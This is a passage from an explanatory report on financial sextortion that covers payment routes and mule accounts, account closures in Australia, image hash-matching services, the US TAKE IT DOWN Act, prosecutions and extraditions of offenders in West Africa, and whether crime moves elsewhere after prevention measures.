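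No company sees the whole route. The table is an inference from the payment methods that FinCEN describes.

| Step | Who can see it | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Victim pays through an app | The app and the victim's bank | The threat, and where the money finally goes |
| Victim buys a gift card | The shop, and the card company when someone redeems it | Who asked for the code |
| Victim sends cryptocurrency | The exchange that sold it | Who controls the receiving wallet |
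| Mule collects from many victims | The app and the mule's bank | Why strangers are sending money |
| Mule sends the money abroad | The money transfer company or exchange | The individual victims |

The companies that can see the mule's account are best placed to detect the scheme, because many victims' payments arrive there. US law protects banks that share information with one another about suspected money laundering, but sharing is voluntary. Payment companies also don't see the threat itself, which a social platform holds, and they would need to receive it quickly to stop the transfer.

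Mules also make it harder to tell where offenders live. FinCEN ranked the locations of people involved in suspicious transactions, and Côte d'Ivoire came first, the United States second and the Philippines third. Nigeria came ninth, although the FBI has traced many cases there. The United States probably ranks high because of mules more than extorters. One group of American launderers used online payment systems to collect money for offenders in Nigeria, according to the indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Money Launderer Tied To Nigerian Sextortion Scheme Pleads Guilty* (2025).

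### Closing accounts in Australia

Australia has the longest record of closing the accounts that receive the money. Operation Huntsman, a joint effort by the Australian Federal Police (AFP) and the financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, began in June 2022. The AFP first announced the closure of more than 500 bank, financial services and digital currency accounts. The total had passed 1,800 by the AFP's 2024 release *Promising results as sextortion reports drop but concern for children remains*, and AUSTRAC later put it at more than 3,000.

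Reports of sextortion to the police-led Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation fell from an average of 300 a month in 2023 to 93 a month in the first half of 2024. The Australian Federal Police attributed the fall to public awareness and work with the financial sector. They also said that offenders regularly complained to one another online about how hard it was to get money from young Australians.

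Another police figure suggests that the fall began earlier than that comparison implies. The Australian Federal Police counted 1,554 sextortion-related reports in the year to June 2024. If the centre received 560 of them in the last six months, it received 994 in the second half of 2023, or about 166 a month. For 2023 as a whole to average 300 a month, the first half must have averaged about 434. If the police counted the same kinds of report each time, the steepest fall came around the middle of 2023, about a year after the closures began.

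That timing is consistent with the closures having worked, but the awareness campaigns could also explain the decline. A worldwide decline is an unlikely explanation, since reports of financial sextortion to NCMEC in the United States rose by about a third from 2023 to 2024. Something specific to Australia probably mattered. But offenders who find Australians unprofitable can easily contact teenagers in other countries, so some of the harm avoided in Australia may have moved elsewhere.

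The number of closures also shows how easily offenders can replace accounts. The total would have levelled off if mules had been scarce, but it kept growing, and AUSTRAC still describes mules and receiving accounts as targets of the operation. The better measure would be how much money each account had collected before it closed, because closing an account after its second victim disrupts the offender more than closing it after its fiftieth.

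PayPal told the AP that it had deleted three mule accounts that reporters had linked to extorters in Nigeria, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel. Here too, it is unclear whether PayPal deleted the accounts soon after they were opened, which would suggest that its own checks had worked, or only after the reporters found them. Three accounts are also too few to show how much of the traffic PayPal catches.

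Closing an account can harm an earlier victim who was threatened into passing on money. A teenager in this position may lose his account and come under suspicion when he needs help. FinCEN treats rapid transfers through a young person's account as a possible sign of coercion, so banks have a reason to contact the customer before treating him as an accomplice.

### Finding a victim while he is still paying

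Banks can also look for victims. National Australia Bank produces daily alerts for customers whose payments resemble sextortion, mainly to find people who have told nobody. Staff review the alerts each business day and pass likely victims to the police-led centre, which phones them. In one case, the signs were late-night payments to new payees and an account emptied in a single night. The customer had not reported the crime. According to FATF, the bank referred him within a few hours, and the offenders were still pressing him for money when the police called.

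The call did more than a blocked payment could have, because it put the victim in touch with someone who knew what was happening. The weakness is that such calls are made during working hours. FATF found that victims usually pay between 7pm and 7am, so a boy who pays on a Friday evening might not hear from anyone until Monday. To help someone like the boy in Missouri, who died within 90 minutes, the alert would have to reach a person on duty at night.

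Payment data can also help police. In a Canadian case, a victim reported paying CAD 400 over a sexual video, and a company that handled the payments had independently flagged them. FINTRAC combined this information and gave police account numbers at several banks. This helped police investigate the offender, but only after the victim had paid.

Finding these payments among ordinary ones is hard. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in 100,000 transfers by teenagers is an extortion payment, and that a rule catches 80% of those payments but flags 1% of innocent ones. The rule would raise about 1,250 false alarms for every extortion payment it caught. A stricter rule that caught as many but flagged only one innocent transfer in 10,000 would raise about 12. This is why the notices tell banks to combine signs, such as a new payee, the time of night and a rapidly emptying account.

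The most obvious sign of a sextortion payment is a plea in the note attached to it. FINTRAC says that such notes often distinguish sextortion payments from others, but they can't identify many of these payments. One large payment company that FATF consulted found that only a small percentage of payments linked to online child exploitation had notes, and only a fraction of those notes would raise suspicion.

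It is harder for offenders to hide the pattern in the receiving account, where young people with no connection to one another pay the same stranger once or twice in quick succession. Mules can obscure this pattern by spreading the payments over more accounts, but each extra account takes them time and exposes someone else to detection.

FinCEN asked banks to put a specific label on their reports of suspected sextortion. The label should make it possible to count these reports and check how many led to a closed account or a call to a victim. Filing a report doesn't by itself stop the payment, so the number of reports alone would be a poor measure of prevention.

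### Limits and warnings on gift cards

A shop or card company could limit how many gift cards a customer can buy in a day, or warn buyers about blackmail. A limit should most help adults who try to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars. It would do little for a minor making payments of $10 to $50, because a shop can't set a limit that low without turning away ordinary customers.

Someone buying gift cards for a caller posing as a tax official can learn from a notice at the till that he is being defrauded, but a sextortion victim already knows that the person demanding the cards is a criminal. It would be more useful to tell him that the blackmail is a common scheme, that paying seldom ends it and where he can get help at once. This warning would need to appear online as well as in shops, since a teenager can buy a digital card on his phone.

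The card company has another opportunity to stop the money when someone redeems the card. FinCEN's warning signs include a series of unusual card purchases followed by redemption in a different jurisdiction. A company could hold such cards for a day, which would give the victim time to report the code. Tourists and people with family abroad would also have to wait, and a mule in the victim's own country could avoid the delay by redeeming the card there.

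### How offenders have changed their methods

Offenders have changed payment methods over the years, but the evidence doesn't show how quickly they react to a particular obstacle. The decline of Western Union in the Scam Survivors reports looks more like a gradual shift towards whatever victims use than a response to any one measure.

The change may have been faster in Singapore. The extortion letters of March and April 2024 relied on bank accounts, while the senders of emails that November asked for cryptocurrency. The police have not said that the same people were behind both, but if they were, they changed payment method within about eight months.

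FinCEN reports that offenders increasingly tell victims to attach harmless-looking notes to their payments, and that mules increasingly convert the money into cryptocurrency. Both adaptations directly affect detection. The notice gives no starting date for either trend, so it isn't possible to say how soon they followed closer monitoring by banks.

These changes also depend on what the victim is able to do. An offender may prefer cryptocurrency, but a frightened 15-year-old has to be able to buy it. FATF considers teenagers quicker than adults to adopt new payment methods, which makes this a smaller obstacle. Identity checks at an exchange would still stop some teenagers, and each extra step gives the victim more time to think or to tell someone.

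### What payment controls can't reach

Fabricated images change little about the payment stage of the crime. FinCEN reports that offenders have used manipulated images against people who refused to send real ones, as happened to Lincoln in the Australian interviews. Such a victim's bank would see the same pattern of payments as if he had sent a real photograph. Payment controls therefore apply to financial schemes with either kind of image, and their value hardly depends on what share of cases involve fabricated ones, which is uncertain.

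Some schemes with fabricated images may be easier to notice. The 50-year-old in Singapore who lost $20,000 made a payment large enough for a bank to question, unlike a boy who sends $50. A school that receives a blackmail demand would normally need more than one person to approve a payment.

Payment controls can't affect demands for sexual images or contact, and only half of the victims in the Australian survey of teenagers faced a financial demand. Firms that cut off card payments to nudify services act at a different point in the crime, when the offender buys the image.

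They also act only on victims who try to pay. If half of all cases involve a financial demand and 30% of those victims pay, as in the Danish police cases, 15 cases in every 100 reach this step. Suppose that companies stop half of them and that half of the blocked offenders get their money another way:

0.15 × 0.50 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.0375

That is about four cases in 100, or 1.5 if 80% of the blocked offenders succeed another way. The rates for blocking and substitution are guesses. The starting share could also be much lower than 15%, since only 5% of all victims in the Australian survey had sent money.

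In these cases the offender goes unpaid, but the victim has still received the threat. But the calculation leaves out deterrence. In the first version, offenders' income from all financial cases falls by a quarter, which might persuade some to return to other frauds. Those who stay could make up the loss by contacting a third more people, which mass messaging makes easy.

A blocked payment can also put the victim in more danger for a few hours, because he has a deadline, believes that paying is his only way out, and now can't pay. A bank or app that stops the transfer should explain why and immediately connect him to someone who can help, as the Australian police do by telephone.

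## Do image removal, reporting and refusing to pay limit the harm?

A victim who refuses to pay, or whose bank stops the payment, still has to worry that the offender will release the picture. Removal services try to keep it off the platforms where friends and relatives would see it.

### How hash matching works

Hash matching lets a platform recognise a picture without holding a copy of it. It uses a hash, a short code that software computes from the picture:

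1. Software shrinks the picture to a small grey version and turns the pattern of light and dark into a string of ones and zeros.
2. The service adds this code to a list and shares the list with the platforms that take part.
3. When someone uploads a picture, the platform computes its code in the same way and compares it with the list.
4. If the two codes are close enough, the platform blocks the picture or passes it to a moderator.

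One widely used method turns a picture into a code of 256 binary digits. Two unrelated pictures agree on about half of the digits by chance, so a pair that differs in only 20 or 30 is almost certainly the same picture. Matching has to allow for small differences because apps often resize and compress pictures. The code holds far too little information for anyone to rebuild the picture from it.

Three free services use the method for victims.

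| Service | Who can use it | What leaves the victim's device | Who checks the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down, run by NCMEC | Anyone, for sexual images of themselves under 18 | Only the code | Platforms that have joined, in public or unencrypted areas |
| StopNCII, run by a British charity | Adults, for images of themselves | Only the code | Companies that have joined |
| Report Remove, run by the IWF and Childline | People under 18 in the UK | The picture itself | Companies that work with the IWF |

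Nobody at Take It Down or StopNCII sees the picture, which can make the services easier for a frightened person to use. But it also means nobody there has checked it, so a platform should look at a match before treating it as abuse. Report Remove's analysts, by contrast, first confirm that a picture is illegal.

All three depend on companies choosing to take part. According to CyberScoop, US regulators have encouraged platforms to use hashing to keep removed pictures from reappearing, and to share their hashes with NCMEC and StopNCII. An offender who emails the picture to the victim's mother, or sends it in an encrypted chat, would normally avoid the check.

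### What fabrication changes

Hash matching suits victims who took the picture themselves and still have it. A victim whose image was fabricated has a copy only if the offender sends one. The Singapore letters and emails contained the picture, so the recipients had a copy to submit. If the offender has only threatened to create an image, the victim has nothing to submit. A phone filter that blocks incoming nudes could also leave a victim without a copy.

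The codes also cover only pictures that already exist. If an offender generates a second nude from the same profile photograph, its code won't match the list. An offender with real images has a limited number of them, and the victim usually knows which ones. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* (2026) warns that victims may be unable to keep up with newly generated images, because they have to report each one.

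How much this matters for sextortion depends on how hard offenders try. Someone who threatens hundreds of strangers has little to gain from making new pictures of one who won't pay, while a vengeful former partner might do so for months. A platform could instead search for nude pictures that show the victim's face, but it would have to scan everyone's faces, which intrudes far more on privacy than checking pictures against a list of codes.

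### The American removal duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which shares its name with NCMEC's older service, became US law on 19 May 2025. It requires platforms to remove an intimate image, real or fabricated, and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must be signed, show where the image is, state that the person depicted didn't consent, and include contact details. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this duty on 19 May 2026, after platforms had a year to prepare (FTC, 2026).

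The FTC's guidance lists social media, messaging, image sharing and gaming among the services covered. Email providers are exempt. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

The duty helps a sextortion victim only after the offender has released the image, because the victim has to say where it is. Even then, 48 hours is long enough for every friend on a contact list to see it. The law mainly helps by limiting how long the image stays up. Techdirt notes that victims fear the image will appear when someone looks up their name, perhaps years later, when they apply for a job.

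Enforcement has so far consisted mostly of letters. The FTC's chairman wrote to a dozen large companies the week before the deadline, and the agency opened a website for complaints. It then warned 12 nudify sites to comply (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply*, 2026). The Justice Department has brought a criminal case under another part of the Act and seized the web addresses of sites that allegedly published AI-generated images (ZwillGen, *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance*, 2026). In September the FTC explained how to report a slow platform in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), but it doesn't appear to have announced a case against a platform.

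For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the law's deadline. It found some way to report fabricated images on all but one, Apple's App Store. Some routes were hard to find or required an account. Snapchat's menu had an option for reporting threats to leak nudes but none for reporting fakes. Indicator did not test whether platforms acted on reports. In 2024, researchers reported fabricated nudes to X, which did not remove them.

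Some sites may ignore the law altogether. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one that, as far as the researchers know, does not honour any removal requests. This is a bigger problem for celebrities than for most sextortion victims, because most sextortion blackmailers threaten to send the picture to people the victim knows.

Critics expect platforms to remove too much under the Take It Down Act. Platforms have 48 hours to decide and don't have to offer an appeal. They can face penalties for leaving up an unlawful picture but are immune if they remove a lawful one by mistake. People who file false requests face no penalty under the removal rules. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". Techdirt sees the greatest danger for LGBT people and sex workers who post lawful material. President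 Trump has told Congress that he would use the law himself.

Techdirt nevertheless thinks the duty could do "a lot of good" and points out that many platforms already had similar procedures for copyright and abuse images. Branum (2025) argues in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is US Law* that platforms can protect both sides with simple forms, careful review and published data on their decisions. Figures on how many requests platforms reject and how many pictures they restore would help show whether the critics are right.

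The risk of removing too much is smallest for minors, the group that extorters threaten most visibly. A sexual picture of a 16-year-old is illegal whether or not he consented, so a platform that knows his age has little to weigh before removing it. With adults, a platform can't tell from the picture alone whether they agreed to its publication.

### How often offenders carry out the threat

*The impacts of sexual extortion on minors* (Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 studies and is the best summary of what happens to young victims. Two of the studies, both American surveys, found that offenders shared the victim's images in about a quarter of cases. One was a nationally representative survey of 5,568 school students in 2016, and the other questioned young adults and included 572 recent cases that began before the victim was 18. In the second survey, offenders carried out some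 threat in 47.2% of cases, a figure that also includes acts such as stalking, hacking accounts and violence.

Two different samples gave similar results, so the figure of a quarter is fairly credible for sextortion of minors at that time. It is a weaker guide to financial sextortion today, because both surveys came before its recent growth and many of the offenders were partners, who have more reason than strangers to release images. Strangers who want money don't need a reputation for carrying out their threats, since the next victim has never heard of them. The rate for these offenders is probably below a quarter, but the surveys can't confirm that.

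The figure allows a rough estimate of what hash matching can prevent. Suppose that offenders release images in 25% of cases, that matching blocks a quarter of these releases, and that half of the blocked offenders find another way:

0.25 × 0.25 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.031

That is about three releases prevented per 100 cases. The last two rates are guesses, and the block rate would be lower for new fabricated pictures.

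The estimate leaves out any benefit the service may have for victims whose images never appear. *Breaking the silence* (Wang, 2025), a study of 175 victims who posted on Reddit, identifies uncertainty about when and where the images will appear as the feature that most distinguishes sextortion from other abuse involving intimate images. Submitting a code gives victims something useful to do other than pay. A good evaluation would therefore check whether people who use these services pay less often, as well as how many uploads the platforms block.

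### Does paying end the demands?

In a Thorn survey of 2,097 victims aged 13 to 25, cited by Wolbers and colleagues, threats continued for 64% of those who complied. NCMEC goes further and tells families that paying or cooperating "rarely stops blackmail". The survey suggests threats stopped for about a third, although complying could mean sending more images as well as paying.

Neither statement shows the effect of paying, because that requires a comparison with victims who refused. Some offenders may give up within hours when a person refuses, and others may become more aggressive. People who paid and were then left alone may also be less likely to answer a survey about it.

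The advice not to pay is still sound. A victim who pays is certain to lose the money and shows the offender that they can pay, and the offender keeps the picture either way. A victim who has already paid can still stop paying.

### How many victims tell someone, and how soon

Very few young victims go to the police. In the 2016 school survey, 5% of 12- to 17-year-olds had experienced sextortion, and 6.9% of these said they had reported it to police. That 6.9% is only about 19 students, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but other studies support the finding that most victims don't report.

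Fear and shame were the main reasons victims stayed silent. Some children had reason to fear the police as well as the offender. In one early study, a minority said police had considered taking action against them over the pictures they had sent. A child who sent no pictures has less reason to fear this, though he may not know it.

The review contains much less information on how quickly victims tell someone. In one survey, 26.9% said the threats lasted more than six months and 17% said less than a week. These figures mostly describe an older form of the crime, in which the offender was often a partner. In financial cases, the first few hours matter most, so researchers should ask how many hours passed before the victim told anyone.

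### Can victims simply say the picture is fake?

As more people learn that software can fabricate nudes, sextortion victims can more plausibly say that a picture is fake, even when it is real, because viewers may have no way to check. If relatives and friends believe them, or are at least unsure, the threat loses some of its force.

The Singapore emails offer slight support, because the authorities said publicly that the pictures were fabricated and no recipient was known to have paid. But the recipients were mostly officials who could turn to their employer for help, and the demand was unusually large, so the result may not apply to a teenager who is alone at night.

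The evidence is stronger that fabricated pictures harm people even when others know they are fake. In October 2023, classmates of two American high school students used nudify tools on pictures from the students' social media profiles. Miers describes how the families later called for federal action at a hearing. People who only fear such pictures are also harmed. Ding and colleagues report that schools in Australia and South Korea have let students remove their photographs from yearbooks.

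Claiming that a real picture is fake also has drawbacks for the victim. He has to lie to the people whose help he needs, and the offender may have the conversation in which the victim sent it. A parent who believes the picture is fake may also not realise how frightened their child is or why. Saying that a picture might be fake is therefore more useful with colleagues and acquaintances than with close family.

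On this evidence, deniability probably weakens some threats but doesn't remove the blackmailer's leverage. Researchers could test this without showing anyone a sexual picture by describing a case to parents, telling half of them beforehand how common fabricated nudes are, and comparing what the two groups say they would believe and do. Helplines can already tell callers that relatives are increasingly likely to have heard of this crime and to recognise the sender as a criminal.

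### Suicide risk

NCMEC's analysis of 1,428 reports from 2013 to 2016 found that 4% of victims had harmed themselves, or had threatened or attempted suicide. This percentage doesn't apply to all victims, because people who report tend to have more serious cases, while a company's report may contain nothing about the child's state of mind. The analysis also predates most financial sextortion, in which the pressure can build much faster.

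At least three dozen deaths among American boys have been linked to sextortion, and the true number may be higher because families may never find the messages. The link is well documented in individual cases, but researchers can't yet say which victims face the greatest danger. Shame, isolation and hopelessness recur across the studies. In one, 96% of 81 victims said they had felt alone.

Most victims survive, and the crisis can pass quickly once someone else knows. This is a strong reason for parents to tell children in advance that they won't be angry, and for platforms to offer immediate help along with a reporting form.

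### Helplines and education

Wolbers and colleagues recommend age-appropriate lessons, easier reporting and early help, but their review covers the effects of the crime and doesn't test whether such measures work. The fall in Australian reports followed both public campaigns and the closure of payment accounts, so it can't show how much the campaigns contributed.

Lessons can try to change whether pupils send a picture, pay or tell someone. Only the last two decisions matter when the offender fabricates the picture, so a lesson that deals only with sending nudes may leave those victims feeling that nobody will believe them. Evaluators should measure payments and how long victims take to seek help, not just how much pupils remember.

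Schools also can't assume that victims and offenders are different children. In the 2016 survey, 73% of the minors who had sextorted someone had also been victims. Respondents answered only once, so the survey can't show which came first, and some cases may have been mutual threats within a relationship.

Victims who search for help can find another fraud instead. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) obtained a temporary court order against Digital Forensics Corporation, which sold "sextortion assistance". Smalley's *FTC* (2026) reports the agency's allegations that the firm collected at least $60 million between February 2023 and July 2026, invented chat transcripts, and told customers that ignoring the blackmailer was the last thing they should do. Its first package cost $1,499 to $20,000, and even the lowest price was more than twice the median demand in the Scam Survivors reports. The case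 is undecided, and the firm did not respond to Smalley's request for comment.

If the allegation is correct, the firm took about $17 million a year, equal to nearly 40% of the losses that sextortion victims reported to the FBI in 2025. Free helplines could prevent some of this loss by appearing above such firms in search results.

### Where a threatened person can get help

NCMEC advises victims to get help before deciding whether to pay. The FBI recommends ignoring and blocking the offender. Before blocking the offender, victims should save the messages, account names and payment details, because police and platforms may need them. The services below are free.

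| Country | Under 18 | Adults | If someone is thinking about suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NCMEC, 1-800-843-5678; Take It Down | FBI, 1-800-225-5324; StopNCII | Call or text 988 |
| United Kingdom | Childline, 0800 1111; Report Remove | Police, 101; StopNCII | Samaritans, 116 123 |
| Canada | Cybertip.ca; Take It Down | Local police; StopNCII | Call or text 988 |
| Australia | Kids Helpline, 1800 55 1800; eSafety | eSafety; StopNCII | Lifeline, 13 11 14 |

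Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services.

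## Do criminal law and arrests reach the offenders?

Helplines and removal services protect the victim, but the offender stays free to threaten someone else. Stopping him usually takes an arrest, and police first need an offence to charge him with. Legislators wrote many laws on intimate images with real photographs in mind, so it isn't obvious that threatening to release a fabricated image is a crime.

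### Is a threat with a fabricated image a crime?

US federal extortion law covers threats to injure someone's reputation that are sent across state or national borders to obtain money or another "thing of value". A false picture can damage a reputation too, so prosecutors don't need to prove that the image is real or even exists. But the maximum sentence for this kind of threat is only two years.

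Prosecutors therefore add other charges. In the case described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Delaware Woman Arrested for International Sextortion and Money Laundering Scheme*, they also alleged cyberstalking, money laundering and wire fraud. When the victim is a child, laws against sexual exploitation allow much longer sentences. John (2026) reports in *Nigerian Extradited to U.S. for Fatal Sextortion of Minor* that a man accused over the death of a teenager in Mississippi faces up to life in prison.

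These heavier charges may not fit fabricated images as well. The most serious one applies to someone who gets a child to take part in sexual conduct in order to produce a picture of it. That covers a stranger who gets a boy to photograph himself, but may not cover one who alters the boy's profile photograph, because the boy took part in no sexual conduct. Another federal offence covers altered images of identifiable children, with a maximum of 15 years instead of 30. Fabrication can therefore lower the sentence an offender risks, although the threat is still a crime.

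The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is better known for requiring platforms to remove intimate images, but it also covers threats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, it is a crime to threaten to publish an intimate image, real or forged, "for the purpose of intimidation, coercion, extortion, or to create mental distress". The offender doesn't have to want money, so the offence could cover a man who only demands a reply. The maximum sentence for a threat with a forgery is 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor. For a real image, the maximums are two and three years.

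The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a "digital forgery" to be indistinguishable from an authentic picture to a reasonable person. A crude composite therefore falls outside the definition, even if it frightens the person who receives it. As image generators improve, more fakes will meet the definition. The Act also doesn't define "publish", so courts may have to decide whether emailing a picture to the victim's mother counts.

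The law in England and Wales is worded more broadly. Blackmail is an unwarranted demand with menaces for money or other property, whether or not the threat concerns something true, and carries up to 14 years in prison. Since January 2024 it has also been an offence to threaten to share a picture that "shows, or appears to show" someone in an intimate state. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the picture exists, and the maximum sentence is two years.

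*Deepfake Sextortion in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (2026), a legal analysis, nevertheless finds no settled way to classify the crime. It rejects the ideas that liability requires an authentic image and that intimate-image abuse is mainly a wrong of publication. It argues that the harm begins when a believable threat limits what the victim can do. It also considers the objection that damage to reputation belongs in civil courts, which leave more room for error and satire, and responds that coercion sets sextortion apart from comment. This is convincing because a demand backed by a threat isn't satire, whatever the picture shows.

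The analysis is less convincing when it says existing offences cover only authentic images. That was true of the English offence of 2015, but the wording "appears to show" covers fakes. Its recurring example is Cara Hunter, a Northern Irish politician. Fabricated pornography of her circulated during an election campaign, and it was unclear which offences applied, but the case involved circulation rather than a demand. The analysis also proposes a new offence that wouldn't require proof of intent. This might help against classmates who say they were joking, but it would add little against an extorter, whose message already proves his intent.

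The table compares the main situations. Its entries are inferences from the wording of the offences.

| Situation | US federal law | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for money, convincing fake | Extortion; TAKE IT DOWN threat offence | Blackmail; threat to share an intimate image |
| Demand for money, obvious fake | Extortion | Blackmail; threat offence if the picture still "appears to show" the victim |
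| Demand for sexual images | Threat offence; extortion if the images count as a "thing of value"; enticement if the victim is a minor | Threat offence; other sexual offences, depending on what the victim has to do |
| Demand for a reply or contact | Threat offence | Threat offence |
| No image exists | Extortion; threat offence less certain | Blackmail if the demand is for money; threat offence |

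Victims who want to sue face a larger gap. NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* notes that the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives them no express right to sue. A 2022 federal law does, but it is unsettled whether that law covers forgeries. Gaps in the laws of the offender's own country can matter even more, because extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Blackmail for money is a crime nearly everywhere, so this requirement is more likely to protect offenders who demand something other than money.

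### How fabrication changes the evidence

Police can't enforce even a clear law if they can't find the offender. Wyss and colleagues argue that fabricated images make offenders harder to identify. Their scenarios show which evidence could disappear, but they aren't based on case data, so they don't show how often investigations fail as a result.

During a long conversation across two platforms, the offender can accidentally reveal something about himself, and each platform may hold different registration details that police can compare. If he starts with a fabricated image, the contact is shorter and may take place on only one platform.

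A generated picture also reveals less about the offender. A video that a former partner filmed may show his flat or his tattoos, and few other people could have had it. Anyone with an internet connection could have made a fake from the victim's public photographs, so there are many more possible suspects.

Fabricating an image also leaves new traces. The offender's phone or computer may hold the software, the original photograph and copies of the fake, and the company that runs the image service may have records of him. Wyss and colleagues point out that police usually need a suspect before they can obtain this evidence. It is therefore more useful for proving a case against an offender than for finding him.

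Police might partly get around this by starting with the victim's photograph. Victims often recognise the profile picture that the offender altered, and a company could search its uploads for that picture. This would work only with companies that store uploads and answer police requests, which many nudify services may not do.

Police probably lose less evidence in financial schemes than the scenarios suggest, because the offender's identity in the conversation was usually false anyway and he still has to collect the money. Offenders can also create new links between cases, as with the near-identical Singapore emails, which made it easy to connect more than 100 reports. The four Australian victims who faced demands for money had all met the offender online before he used a fake, so police could have examined those conversations.

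### Arrests and extraditions

Police can most easily reach offenders who live near their victims. James Strahler, the Ohio man who threatened the mothers of the women he harassed, received a 15-year sentence. In such cases the main obstacle can be getting police to act, as three of the Australian victims found when they reported the abuse.

Cases against strangers abroad take much longer. The ones below all involved the death of an American teenager.

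| Victim | Outcome | Time since the death |
|---|---|---|
| Boy of 17 in Michigan, March 2022 | Two brothers extradited from Nigeria, 17.5 years each, September 2024 | About 2 years 5 months |
| Boy of 15 in Ohio, October 2021 | Two men sentenced to 10 years each in Côte d'Ivoire, June 2026 | About 4 years 8 months |
| Boy of 15 in New York, March 2021 | Three men sentenced to 10 years each in Côte d'Ivoire, July 2026 | About 5 years 4 months |

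The Michigan case comes from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nigerian Brothers Sentenced in Sextortion Scheme that Resulted in Death of Teen*, and the other two from EconoTimes' *Justice Department Details Cross-Border Sextortion Cases Tied to U.S. Child Deaths* (2026). Sentences vary considerably. Three men in Côte d'Ivoire received 20 years over the death of a boy in California, and their money launderer received 10. In a Pennsylvania case, a third Nigerian defendant received five years (Ogunsemore, *Third Nigerian jailed five years in US over sextortion case*, 2026).

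Côte d'Ivoire doesn't extradite its citizens, so American prosecutors have to help convict suspects there. In one investigation, Ivorian officers made the arrests, and the Americans compiled the evidence and presented it to the Ivorian authorities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2025). This approach depends on local courts having the time and will to try the case.

Nigeria extradites suspects, but slowly. In August 2023, Nigerian police arrested the man accused in the Mississippi case, and he reached the United States three years later. Another man arrived the same day, almost five years after his alleged offence, according to IANS (2026). Neither has stood trial.

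The U.S. Embassy and Consulate in Nigeria's *United States (U.S.) and Nigeria Deepen Collaboration Against Sextortion, Romance Scams* counts 41 extraditions since 2022, compared with five between 2012 and 2021. The 41 may include extraditions for crimes other than sextortion. Extraditions have slowed recently, with five in the first ten months of 2026, compared with an average of nine a year from 2022 to 2025.

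The largest round of arrests came in the summer of 2025, when Interpol coordinated an operation against romance scams and sextortion in 14 African countries. Police arrested 260 people and identified 1,463 victims, who had lost about $2.8 million. In Côte d'Ivoire, they arrested 24 people and identified 809 victims, or about 34 for each arrest. Because the operation also targeted romance scams, many of the 260 may never have committed sextortion.

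On 4 December 2026, the American authorities announced the Ivorian sentences and Meta announced that it had removed 1.8 million suspected sextortion accounts. EconoTimes reports that Meta and TRM Labs, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, assisted the investigations. It lists 13 men linked to cases in which American children died, and eight more defendants awaiting trial in Côte d'Ivoire.

Removing accounts is far quicker than building cases. EconoTimes' *Meta Removed 1.8 Million Suspected Sextortion Accounts in West Africa* (2026) describes a separate operation in the region that involved more than 3.7 million accounts and other platform assets but only 28 arrests.

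### Do arrests deter?

NCMEC received more than 163,000 reports of financial sextortion from the start of 2022 to August 2026, or about 4,000 for each of the 41 extraditions from Nigeria. This comparison is rough because some of the extraditions were for other crimes, many of the reports concern offenders in other countries, and one offender can generate many reports.

If about 14,000 people ran the accounts that Meta removed, which is only a rough estimate, the 260 arrests in the Interpol operation would be about 2% of them. A sextortion offender's actual risk of arrest is probably lower, because the operation also targeted romance scammers and covered countries outside Meta's count.

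Such a risk is unlikely to frighten many people who need money now. A 20-year term may also change little if hardly anyone expects to serve it, and FRONTLINE reports that most sextortion crimes are never solved. The student in Lagos seems not to have feared arrest much, since he let journalists photograph him on condition that they withhold his full name.

Arrests can still prevent harm by stopping active offenders. The brothers in the Michigan case had extorted more than 100 people, at least 11 of them minors. Arresting the two could have spared many later victims, unless other scammers contacted the same people.

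Deterrence should work better on former partners and classmates, because the victim can name them and the local police can visit them. They also have more to lose locally, such as a job or a place at school. No study has tested this for threats with fabricated images.

Rising reports don't prove that arrests have failed, since the rise might have been steeper without them. A better test would compare the change in new threats from a city after well-publicised arrests there with the change in similar cities without arrests. Platforms can often see roughly where an account logs in, so researchers could count threats by city. If a city produced 1,000 reports a month, chance alone would typically move the figure by about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so a lasting fall of 10% would stand out. Researchers would also have to check whether the offenders had moved to another city or another fraud,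 and ask scammers how likely they think arrest is.

The December 2026 action will be hard to evaluate this way because the sentences, the extraditions and the mass removal of accounts all came within about six months. If reports from West Africa fall in early 2027, nobody will be able to tell which of these measures caused the drop.

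## Which measures prevent the most harm once offenders adapt?

Police catch so few extorters that most prevention has to work on people who remain free to try something else. How much a measure achieves therefore depends heavily on the substitution rate, which so far has only been guessed at. Economists offer little help because they have largely ignored how to break up harmful markets, according to *How to Disrupt a Market* (2026), which takes cybercrime as its main example. Research on other crimes gives better clues.

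### How often crime moves elsewhere

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention measures and concluded that displacement is the exception. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, evaluators checked for displacement 572 times and saw signs of it in 26% of the checks. In 27%, they saw a diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime also fell beyond what the measure targeted. In the 13 evaluations that allowed a comparison with the measure's overall effect, less crime tended to move to other places than the measure prevented.

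The 26% is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of offenders who switched, so a check in which one thief in 20 moved on counts the same as one in which they all did. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that many of the evaluations had designs too weak for confident conclusions. Almost half of the checks looked at crime moving to another place, and only 9% looked at a change of method, which is the main worry with sextortion. Offenders may also have switched to crimes that are hard to detect, and the center gives internet fraud as an example.

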